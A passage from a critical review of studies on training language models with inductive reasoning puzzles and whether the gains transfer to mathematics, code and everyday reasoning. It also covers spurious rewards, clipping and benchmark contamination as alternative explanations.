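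The paper's abstract mentions a gain of more than 10%. For this figure, a problem counts as solved if any of the three models solves it, so achieving the gain in practice would require someone who already knows which answer is right. Repeated attempts by a single model would also raise a score of this kind.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the models reasoned inductively more often. They had OpenAI's o4-mini pick out inductive sentences and found more of them after training. But their instructions to o4-mini listed "therefore", "thus" and "hence" as signs of induction, and these words are at least as common in deduction. They told it to leave out single-step deductions, but it could easily have counted longer deductive arguments as induction.

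### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model invent problems and solve them. In each problem, the model had to find a missing output (deduction), input (abduction) or program (induction). The researchers supplied no mathematics or programming problems, and their only starting example was a program that returns its input unchanged.

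The model is rewarded for inventing problems it can solve only sometimes. The reward is 1 minus the model's success rate on the problem, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. For example, the model receives 0.875 for a problem it solves in one attempt out of eight, and 0.5 for one it solves half the time.

In an induction problem, the model is given half of the input-output pairs and must write a program that also works on the hidden half, so a lookup table would fail. But the model is also given a message about the program, which it wrote when it generated the problem. Zhao and colleagues added the message because infinitely many programs fit any set of examples, and they put no limits on what the message can reveal. Some of these problems may be closer to writing a program from a description, as in CodeSeq.

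Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 27.5% to 38.4%, and its average on three programming benchmarks from 52.0% to 55.2%. A version of the model specialised in code rose from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics and from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming. The mathematics gains are large given that the training used only programs. SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained the same Qwen2.5-7B on 8,500 mathematics problems, reached 38.5%.

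Some of this is due to the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is a base model with little training in answering questions. The instruction-tuned version already scores 37.0% in mathematics, so much of the 10.9-point gain may be ability that other kinds of training would also bring out.

Zhao and colleagues compare their results with those of six models trained on ordinary programming problems, whose mathematics scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. That comparison is a bit unfair, because four of the six started from the instruction-tuned version and had less room to improve. The two that started from the code-specialised version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points from the same starting version, so its mixture of problems seems to help mathematics more than ordinary programming practice does.

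To see which parts of the mixture mattered, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B in several other ways:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 52.0 |
| Deduction only | 32.0 | 54.6 |
| Deduction and abduction | 33.3 | 54.2 |
| All three | 38.4 | 55.2 |
| All three, without showing earlier problems when inventing new ones | 33.1 | 54.4 |
| All three, with training only in solving problems | 36.0 | 54.8 |

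Without induction, the model scored 5.1 points lower in mathematics and 1.0 lower in code. Induction seems to account for almost half of the gain in mathematics. This is the most favourable result for induction in any of these studies.

The estimate is uncertain, however. Two of the six mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each and another has 40, so one extra AIME problem moves the average by more than half a point. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is roughly 3 points. A change unrelated to removing induction also did just as much damage. The model in the fifth row of the table practised all three kinds of problem but didn't see earlier problems when it invented new ones, and it lost 5.3 points in mathematics.

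The result for code is also odd, because induction is the only kind of problem in which the model has to write a program as its answer, so we might expect removing it to hurt programming more than mathematics. Removing it may also have reduced the total amount of practice, since each training step normally included 64 problems of each kind. A model trained only on induction would help to show what induction contributes, but the only single-task model in the comparison was trained on deduction.

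### Training on ARC and list functions

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present more than 100 puzzle generators, including ones for list functions, ARC tasks and number sequences. They used GRPO to train the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle at a time and tested it on others.

Training on the "algorithmic" category, which includes list functions, raised the model's score on algebra puzzles from 23.8% to 52.9% and on geometry puzzles from 0.8% to 23.2%. But list functions are only one of 32 tasks in the category, and some of the others, such as counting primes, are much closer to mathematics.

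Training may also have improved the model's answer formatting more than its skills. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points, although it remained poor at the games themselves. It more likely learned to format its answers correctly, which earned a bonus in the reward, than learned a great deal of algebra from games it still played badly. The starting score of 0.8% in geometry also suggests that format was a problem. One of the geometry tasks, for example, requires coordinates in brackets, rounded to three decimal places.

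None of the models in this comparison trained on the categories that contain ARC or number sequences. ARC was used only as a test, and scores on it fell from 6.5% to about 4.2% after training on either algebra or games.

Stojanovski and colleagues also tested two mathematics benchmarks, but with models trained on algebra, arithmetic and geometry. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen's score rose by 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained 0.5 points. This is transfer from one kind of mathematics to another, so we can't use it to judge whether training on rule-finding helps.

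Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained on ARC tasks mixed with deductive puzzles. Their dataset, Guru, has six domains: mathematics, code, science, tables, logic, and "simulation", which uses problems from CodeI/O. About 30% of the logic problems they collected came from ARC or from the synthetic grid puzzles that Li, Hu and colleagues built to compare programs with direct prediction. The rest were deductive, such as working out who owns the zebra from a list of clues.

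Training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time generally improved their scores in mathematics, code and science, even when the problems came from another domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the training problems came from the same domain. Training in other domains readily improved scores on MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP, but helped considerably less on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, which are harder.

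Cheng and colleagues suggest that models have already seen a lot of mathematics and code, and that reinforcement learning in almost any domain helps bring out this knowledge. If they are right, grid puzzles could raise a mathematics score without teaching the model anything about finding rules. The ARC scores fit this view. After training on the whole dataset, which includes ARC tasks, the 7B model solved only 3.3% of the ARC test tasks and the 32B model 7.6%. Models that score this low on ARC probably gained little skill from it that they could use elsewhere.

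Training can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model on mathematics, a harder set of problems led to better mathematics results than an unfiltered set, including 58.4% instead of 52.1% on the AMC, another American competition. But the model trained on the harder set scored 73.1% on HumanEval, compared with 82.3% for the one trained on the unfiltered set. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about transfer if they used the same kind of puzzle at different levels of difficulty.

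### The results together

The table gives changes in percentage points. It leaves out CoDI, whose MATH-500 results belong with the next section's tests.

| Study | Model | Training data | Mathematics | Code | Was induction isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Recovering programs | Not tested | HumanEval +7.8, MBPP −8.5 | Not from practice at answering requests |
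| Shao and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Recovering programs, with programming instructions | Not tested | HumanEval +15.0, MBPP +13.6 | Not from extra practice with Python |
| Chen and colleagues (CodeSeq) | Three models, 7B to 32B | Number sequences told as stories | No separate test | +3.8 on average | No, the stories seem to reveal the rule |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Sequences with a gap | +1.0 | +1.3 | Yes |
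| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Sequences with a gap | +2.7 | +2.2 | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | All three kinds of program problem | +10.9 | +3.2 | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Adding induction to the other two kinds | +5.1 | +1.0 | Yes, by removing it |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K +0.5, MATH +9.7 | Not tested | No, there were no inductive puzzles |
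| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | One domain at a time, with some ARC in logic | Mainly on easier tests | Mainly on easier tests | No |

The biggest gains in mathematics come from training that mixed induction with other reasoning or left it out. When researchers isolated induction, scores rose by 1.0 to 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.0 to 2.2 in code. The 5.1-point gain comes from a base model, which had more to gain from almost any training. The two smaller gains in mathematics come from models already trained to answer questions, so they are probably a better guide to what inductive puzzles would add to a finished model. But even those models were small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model that already checks and revises its hypotheses may gain less from easy sequences.

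## Does the training help on tasks unlike those trained on?

Mathematics and code are fairly similar to rule-finding puzzles, since all three involve exact symbols and answers that a computer can check. If training on puzzles teaches a general way of finding rules, it should also help with ordinary language, where rules are looser and the evidence is often ambiguous. Three studies from 2026 tested whether it does.

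Cao and colleagues trained models on one type of reasoning at a time and tested them on tasks in ordinary language. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, introduced CoDI, which trains one model to write rules for another to follow. (This isn't the Wang team behind Hypothesis Search.) Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on everyday situations in which the evidence supports a range of answers. Each team tested its models at several distances from the training data:

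| Distance from training | Cao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind | More number sequences | New questions from the training tasks | New questions about the same sports events |
| New rules or a new type of reasoning | Logical formulas | Held-out language tasks | Sports events with an unfamiliar pattern of results |
| New subject or format | Detective stories, claims from Twitter | Competition mathematics, reading comprehension | Healthcare, exam questions |

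The rows aren't equivalent across studies, because the studies differ in what they count as an unfamiliar task. Cao and colleagues treat WinoWhy, a test of whether an explanation is plausible, as out-of-domain, but CoDI's training tasks include it. Zhang and colleagues' healthcare scenarios cover a new subject but have the same layout as their sports scenarios, with the same four types of question, each answered with a number from 0 to 100.

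### Deduction, induction and abduction trained separately

Cao and colleagues used the three kinds of puzzle from Hu and colleagues' dataset, after correcting the abductive ones. Two teacher models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, generated solutions for two smaller student models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to imitate. For each student-teacher pair, they trained separate models on deduction, induction, abduction and a mixture of the three.

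They also compared four training methods. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters. The other three leave the original parameters unchanged and train new ones. LoRA adds small matrices, up-scaling inserts extra layers, and upcycling adds a second block to every second layer, with a router that chooses between the two blocks. They trained 64 models in total.

Training on one type of puzzle sometimes helped with another and sometimes hurt. When Qwen3-8B learned number sequences from the Qwen teacher by upcycling, its score on deductive puzzles rose from 79.67% to 89.00%, but its score on abductive puzzles fell from 35.33% to 11.00%. When the same training used up-scaling instead, the deductive score fell to 6.33%.

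The five realistic tests are much further from the training puzzles. True Detective has detective stories, and RECV has claims from Twitter and Wikipedia that may be true or false. In αNLI, the model picks the most probable explanation of an event, and in FOLIO, it decides whether a conclusion follows from premises in ordinary English. WinoWhy is the fifth. The table gives the average score across these tests for the best of the four training methods:

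| Trained on | Qwen3-8B, Llama teacher | Qwen3-8B, Qwen teacher | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama teacher | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.42 | 68.42 | 55.41 | 55.41 |
| Deduction | 70.14 | 70.97 | 58.70 | 54.79 |
| Induction | 69.49 | 70.55 | 57.58 | 56.13 |
| Abduction | 69.34 | 67.23 | 56.79 | 59.19 |
| All three | 69.04 | 68.77 | 56.07 | 58.53 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best, followed by induction and then abduction. That order holds with the Llama teacher, but Qwen3-8B gained only 1.72, 1.07 and 0.92 points. When the Qwen teacher trained Llama-3.1-8B, the order reversed, and even the best deduction model did worse than the untrained model. Induction was the only type whose best model, trained on that type alone, beat the untrained model in all four columns of results, by 0.72 to 2.17 points.

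Picking the best of four methods after seeing the results also overstates the benefit of training. Only 30 of the 64 trained models beat their untrained starting point on the realistic average. These were 21 of the 32 models trained from Llama-3.1-8B and nine of the 32 trained from Qwen3-8B.

The gains of up to 14.60 points mentioned in the abstract refer to a single result, in which abduction training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on WinoWhy from 48.60% to 63.20%. Each WinoWhy explanation is either plausible or not, so the model was doing no better than guessing before that training.

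The gains also depended heavily on the test. Of the 64 models, 50 improved on αNLI but only 13 on True Detective, whose long stories are perhaps the least like the training puzzles. Cao and colleagues say that abduction training worked worst on the detective stories, even though detective work is a classic case of abduction. But their full results include a counterexample, since Qwen3-8B got its best score on True Detective, 47.82%, from abduction training with the Llama teacher.

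### Can a model learn from a teacher that is worse than itself?

Llama-3.3-70B was a poor choice of teacher for Qwen3-8B because it was worse at the puzzles. It solved 33.00% of the deductive test puzzles, 55.33% of the inductive ones and 16.00% of the abductive ones, while Qwen3-8B scored 79.67%, 67.33% and 35.33% before any training. Cao and colleagues kept solutions with wrong answers in the training data, so Qwen3-8B learned to imitate a lot of bad reasoning. After training, its puzzle scores fell in 43 of 48 comparisons (16 trained models, each tested on three types of puzzle).

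Qwen3-8B's highest realistic averages, 70.97 for deduction and 70.55 for induction, came from the Qwen teacher. Llama was the better teacher only for abduction and the mixture. These results cast doubt on Cao and colleagues' report that Qwen3-8B's best realistic averages came from the Llama teacher. They suggest that a student learns better from a teacher with a similar style, but this explanation is also doubtful, because the Qwen teacher is the one from the student's own model family.

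Four of the 16 models that learned from Llama improved slightly on the realistic tests, and the other 12 got worse. All four that improved used upcycling, which may do less damage because the router can still send text through the original block. That would explain why these models didn't get worse, but not why they improved.

Better reasoning on the puzzles can't explain every gain on realistic tasks. After deduction training with the Llama teacher and upcycling, Qwen3-8B's average on realistic tasks rose by 1.72 points, but its deductive score fell by about 8 points and its abductive score by 23. The model may have learned a useful habit, such as going through the premises one at a time, even from solutions that were wrong.

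Cao and colleagues give an example from FOLIO in which they say deduction training made Qwen3-8B follow the premises more strictly, but the trained model misread one of them. According to the premises, Barutin Cove is in the South Shetland Islands, and Antarctica is also in those islands. The model has to judge the conclusion that the cove is not in Antarctica. The premises don't settle this, because two places can be in the same islands without one containing the other. The trained model reversed the second premise, concluded that the islands must be in Antarctica, and answered "false", which Cao and colleagues count as a success.

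### CoDI: writing rules for another model

CoDI divides the work between two models, a rule-writer and a solver. The rule-writer gets three examples of a task but not the question the solver must answer, so it can't work out the answer and pass it on. It writes a general rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and a note on when the rule applies. The solver gets this text and the question, but not the examples. Both start as copies of the same model, and training changes only the rule-writer.

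Wang and colleagues took their training tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One task asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. In their illustration, the moves in all three examples cancel out, so every answer is "yes". The new question has four steps north, two south, three east and one west. Given the trained rule-writer's instruction to keep track of coordinates, the solver correctly answered "no". An untrained model, shown the examples directly, matched the question to the example that also had four moves and answered "yes".

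The rule "always answer yes" also fits the three examples. The rule-writer can find a better rule because each example includes the task's instructions. Much of the rule is therefore already in the text, as with CodeSeq's stories, and the rule-writer's job is partly to turn a stated task into a procedure.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the rule-writer on rules from Gemini 3 Flash, keeping only those that worked well with the solver. They then used GRPO. For each set of examples, the rule-writer proposes eight rules and the solver tries them out, so nobody has to supply the correct rule. The reward compares the solver's accuracy with a given rule, *a*, with its recent average on the same task, *b*:

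$$g = \frac{a-b}{\max\left(b^{\alpha}(1-b)^{1-\alpha},\ 0.05\right)}, \qquad R = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\ln(1+10|g|)\,(1+0.5c)$$

Here α is 0.7 when accuracy rises and 0.3 when it falls, and *c* measures the solver's confidence in its answer. Leaving aside confidence, a rule that raises accuracy from 10% to 20% gets a reward of 1.82, while one that raises it from 90% to 100% gets 1.15. As with CodeSeq's bonus for hard problems, GRPO probably cancels much of this difference.

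The table shows the results on the held-out BIG-Bench tasks, MATH-500, StrategyQA and ReClor. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several unstated reasoning steps, and ReClor tests logical reading comprehension.

| Model | Method | Held-out BIG-Bench | MATH-500 | StrategyQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained, answers from examples | 53.33 | 63.13 | 69.97 | 83.60 |
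| | Untrained, writes a rule first | 38.33 | 65.20 | 64.19 | 81.20 |
| | Trained, answers from examples | 55.56 | 65.80 | 73.53 | 85.80 |
| | CoDI | 63.00 | 76.15 | 77.44 | 86.60 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Untrained, answers from examples | 45.00 | 54.00 | 58.95 | 48.00 |
| | Untrained, writes a rule first | 28.00 | 60.00 | 59.97 | 46.40 |
| | Trained, answers from examples | 50.33 | 61.60 | 69.72 | 49.20 |
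| | CoDI | 55.67 | 62.20 | 67.98 | 65.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained, answers from examples | 44.33 | 43.40 | 70.60 | 39.40 |
| | Untrained, writes a rule first | 23.00 | 37.80 | 53.13 | 40.60 |
| | Trained, answers from examples | 45.56 | 50.00 | 81.51 | 45.60 |
| | CoDI | 48.33 | 47.80 | 73.94 | 48.00 |

CoDI beat the untrained models on every test here. On the held-out tasks, Qwen3-4B gained 9.67 points, Gemma 10.67 and Llama 4.00. Judging by the percentages, the held-out test probably has 300 questions, so Qwen's gain would be about 2.4 standard errors and Llama's only about one.

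Models without the training scored much lower on the held-out tasks when they wrote a rule first. Even GPT-5's score fell from 73.67% to 61.67%. The solver no longer sees the examples, so any information the rule leaves out is lost.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *StrategyBench* that the effect of written rules varies by task. They built the benchmark that CoDI uses, and all of them also worked on CoDI. When an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote rules for Qwen3-4B to follow, accuracy rose from 11.18% to 38.58% on logic tasks but fell from 34.31% to 15.90% on numerical ones. In five of six categories, asking for step-by-step reasoning without a written rule worked better than giving the rule alone. Using both worked best in all six, reaching 69.58% on numerical tasks and 55.32% on logic tasks. A larger rule-writer, Qwen3-14B, wrote the best text, but the 8B model's rules often led to more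 correct answers.

### Rule-writing or direct answers?

In nine of the table's 12 comparisons, CoDI did better than the trained models that answered from examples. The exceptions are StrategyQA with both Gemma and Llama, and MATH-500 with Llama. On StrategyQA, Llama scored 81.51% when it answered from the examples and 73.94% with CoDI.

Wang and colleagues don't make clear how they trained the models that answer from examples. They may have trained separate models to answer this way, or tested the CoDI-trained model without its rule-writing step. The second reading would fit their claim that some of the gain remains when the model doesn't write a rule. If that reading is correct, these rows show what the written rule adds at test time, but not whether training on induction beats other training.

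The comparison that does use an equal training budget is with MetaICL, an older method that trains a model on many tasks to answer directly. After MetaICL training, Qwen3-4B scored 28.67% on the held-out tasks and 16.80% on MATH-500, down from 53.33% and 63.13% without training. The training evidently damaged the model, so outscoring the MetaICL-trained model means little.

Some of CoDI's gains probably come from clearer instructions. GEPA, in which Gemini repeatedly improves the prompt, raised Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, the difficult subset of BIG-Bench, from 35.56% to 79.59% without training the model. CoDI reached 82.22%. Qwen3-4B could therefore already do most of these tasks when given clear instructions on how to approach them. GEPA helped much less on the held-out tasks, where it reached 56.88%.

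An experiment with the rules supports the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues removed the procedure, the held-out score fell to 2.67%, well below what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Bad reasoning alone is unlikely to lower the score that far. The procedure normally covers the format of the answer as well as the reasoning, so without it the solver was probably giving answers in a form the automatic checker couldn't match.

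MATH-500 is also an odd test of induction, because three competition problems don't usually share a hidden rule that solves a fourth. Qwen's 13-point gain is large, but it more plausibly came from general advice about working through a problem than from a rule inferred from the examples.

The results also depend on the exact training settings. Wang and colleagues tried ten alternatives, changing one setting at a time, and only one beat the untrained model's 53.33% on the held-out tasks. Setting α to 0.5 for both gains and losses cut the score to 3.67%. If they chose the final settings by looking at these scores, 63.00% is an overestimate.

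### How new were CoDI's test tasks?

CoDI's training list includes 16 of BBH's 23 task families, among them word sorting, logical deduction and the task about returning to the starting point. The BBH questions are new but mostly use rules the model was trained on, so Qwen3-4B's rise from 35.56% to 82.22% is mainly an in-domain result.

It is also unclear how much the held-out tasks differ from the training tasks. Wang and colleagues give separate results for five "out-of-domain" types, but four of these, including elementary mathematics and Boolean expressions, are also on the training list. They may have trained on some versions of a task and tested on others, for example by training on tracking three shuffled objects and testing on five. That would still test whether a rule extends to harder cases, which is a much smaller step than learning an unfamiliar task. CoDI averaged about 93% on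 these five types, compared with 63% on the held-out test as a whole.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the rules drew on all the examples. They removed one of the three examples, had the model write the rule again, and measured how much the rule's meaning changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. Across ten tasks, the average change fell from 0.325 before training to 0.087 afterwards. They take this as evidence that the model had stopped copying individual examples and was finding what the examples had in common.

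Seven of those ten tasks were in the training data, though, so the model could have recognised the task and written a rule it already knew. A model that ignored the examples would get a perfect score of 0. The average change also fell by about 69% on the three tasks outside the training list, which is better evidence. But these tasks come from BIG-Bench too, and the model may know them from its original training. A more convincing test would change the examples so that a different rule fits, and check whether the model's rule changes too.

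### Training on uncertain evidence

Most everyday induction has no single right answer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, teams of five watchmakers compete to assemble watches. Felix loses all three rounds, each time with four different teammates, and the question is how he ranks among 100 random watchmakers. The losses count only slightly against him, because his teammates, tired eyes or blunt tools could also explain them. The answer in the dataset is 34.

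That number comes from a probabilistic program, which describes how hidden causes produce observations and then infers the causes from the observations. A language model wrote both the scenario and the program. The program starts with a range of possible skills for each watchmaker and uses Bayes' rule to find which skills are most probable given the results. Zhang and colleagues produced 14,912 scenarios and 59,633 questions this way, covering sports, healthcare and general subjects.

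They trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on the program's whole range of answers. If the program gives the number *k* a probability of *p<sub>k</sub>* and the model gives it *q<sub>k</sub>*, the training minimises

$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k,$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The model therefore learns to be unsure when the evidence is weak.

To test Llama on new problems, Zhang and colleagues left some patterns of results out of training, such as a player who wins every match but one. Training the model only on sports scenarios substantially reduced its error on these patterns, and also on healthcare scenarios. Training on all three subjects reduced the error further. The paper shows these errors only in a chart, so the exact gains aren't available.

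"Error" here means distance from the program's answer, and the program can be wrong. In a published example, Tariq and Leo win two doubles pickleball matches, then narrowly lose a third when they are tired and the wind is strong. The program puts their probability of comfortably winning a rematch in calm weather the next morning at 0, which can't be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, did worse than the untrained Llama on these questions, which may reflect errors in the programs as much as weakness in Gemini.

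The comparison with people avoids this problem. On held-out sports scenarios, agreement with human judgments (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.509 to 0.775, close to the 0.769 reached by programs from an earlier study. The trained model learned to weigh this sort of evidence about as people do, at least in sports.

The training also helped on OpenEstimate, a test of numerical estimates from real-world data, where Llama's average error fell from 29.0 to 23.3. Its accuracy on five multiple-choice tests rose by 1.0 to 3.6 points. One of these tests, ARC-C, is a science quiz, not a set of Chollet's puzzles.

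Calibration improved more than accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The table shows the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. It includes temperature scaling, a standard fix that raises or lowers a model's confidence on every question without changing its answers.

| Test | Untrained | Temperature scaling only | Training only | Both |
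|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| ARC-C | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.080 |

Temperature scaling alone did better than the training on three of the five tests, but it was tuned on each test separately, while the training used none of them. Combining the two worked best on four tests, so the training did more than generally lower confidence.

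Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama on the same scenarios with only the average answer as the target. Its calibration improved less, and its accuracy on all five tests fell slightly below the untrained model's. So the benefit came from learning a range of answers, not just from practice with the scenarios. But they didn't test whether training on uncertain answers to questions that involve no induction would also correct Llama's overconfidence.

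### Does induction beat other kinds of training?

Only Cao and colleagues trained models on induction and on other types of reasoning under otherwise similar conditions. In 16 comparisons with the same student, teacher and training method, induction training gave a higher realistic average than deduction training eight times and a lower one eight times. The split between induction and abduction was the same. Averaged over all 16 settings, the models scored 60.6 after induction training, 60.0 after deduction and 60.4 after abduction, while the untrained models averaged 61.9. The amount of training differed, since the abductive solutions contained several times as much text as the inductive ones, but these results don't suggest that induction has a special advantage.

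Training improved all three model families in CoDI, but in Cao and colleagues' study the result depended on the student, the teacher and the method. CoDI's training and held-out tasks also resemble each other more than theirs do. Outside mathematics, most gains on tests unlike the training tasks are a few points, and CodeSeq's out-of-domain scores changed by less than two points. The main exceptions are CoDI's results on StrategyQA and ReClor, where Gemma gained 9 and 18 points, and Zhang and colleagues' improvements in estimation and calibration.

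All of the trained models have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, so here too, larger models may gain less.

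## Could something other than induction explain the gains?

A model that scores higher after training on inductive puzzles hasn't necessarily become better at induction. At least five other things could raise the score, and a different experiment would expose each of them:

| Rival explanation | How it could raise a score | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a stronger teacher | The model copies the teacher's careful working, whatever the subject | The same teacher's solutions to problems that need no induction |
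| Practice at the answer format | The checker can read more of the answers | A reward for format alone |
| General data mixed into training | Ordinary instructions or code do the work | The same mixture without the puzzles |
| Benchmark questions seen in pretraining | Training helps the model recall answers | New questions, or a check of whether the model can complete the old ones |
| Chance | The test or the training run was lucky | More questions and repeated runs |

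Imitation is a plausible explanation mainly for the gains from supervised fine-tuning. Llama3-8B could have learned good programming habits from the larger models that wrote CodeSeq's solutions, without getting better at finding rules. Imitation can't explain all the gains, though, because Llama3-8B's programming scores also rose with RL alone, which offers no solutions to copy.

The induction studies control for the effect of general training data better than for other alternative explanations. Training on the general Tülu 3 data alone did not reproduce CodeSeq's gains, and Case2Code's strongest comparison gave both models the same programming instructions. Format, contamination and chance are harder to rule out, and most of the evidence on them comes from research on mathematics.

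### Rewarding wrong answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. (This isn't the Shao team behind Case2Code.) The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| The model earned a reward when | Change on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | +29.1 |
| its answer matched the original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
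| its answer matched a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| a coin flip came up heads | +21.4 |
| it put any answer in a box | +13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. The exception was AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other four kinds of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

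Two other model families, Llama and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI), mostly stayed flat or got worse with random and wrong rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which several induction studies use, clearly improved with every reward except the random one.

Much of the gain came from a change in whether the models wrote code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28.0% of the others. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share of answers with Python above 90%. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points, because that model does better when it reasons in words. When Qwen2.5-7B improved, almost all of its gain came from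 problems on which it stopped writing code.

Changing the prompt alone can have an effect this large. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that a prompt with irrelevant text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

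### Why would a coin flip help?

GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so random rewards should push correct answers down as often as up. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has moved more than about 20% from its old value, clipping blocks updates that would move it further away but allows those that would move it back.

A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and can cross either. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because a probability can't exceed 1, only the lower limit takes effect, and it stops downward pushes. Random rewards should therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most confidently.

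Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the CodeSeq team, dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. Shao and colleagues had found no reliable improvement without clipping, although some runs did well by chance. The February 2026 revision of their paper still gives clipping as the explanation.

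Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose *n* of *G* attempts are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct attempts together receive a learning signal, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, of

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}.$$

Under the paper's formula, random rewards leave an average signal of zero, however strong the model is. The formula can help explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

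Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found another problem with this proposal. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Answer quality can't explain the difference, since it was the same for both.

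### Had Qwen seen the questions before?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each benchmark question and checked how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
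| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, which is very hard to explain unless the questions were in its training data. The scores of zero on the newer AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench support the same conclusion.

To test whether random rewards work on unseen problems, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on calculations with five or ten steps. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that contamination, not the model's mathematical strength, explains the success of random rewards on MATH-500.

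Wu and colleagues' evidence of contamination is strong, but their conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Unlike the problems in MATH-500, the new ones have long decimal answers that the model almost never gets exactly right, so they had to give partial credit for close answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that surprising RL results of this kind mostly appear when a model is already good at the task, so random rewards may have failed on the new problems because the calculations were hard.

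Format also explains part of the MATH-500 result. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message, substantially lowered the base models' scores. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only restored the score it gets without the template.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with wrong rewards, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, but the text as a whole became less so. Copying activity from certain layers of the trained model into the original reproduced much of the accuracy gain in Qwen but very little of it in Llama. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

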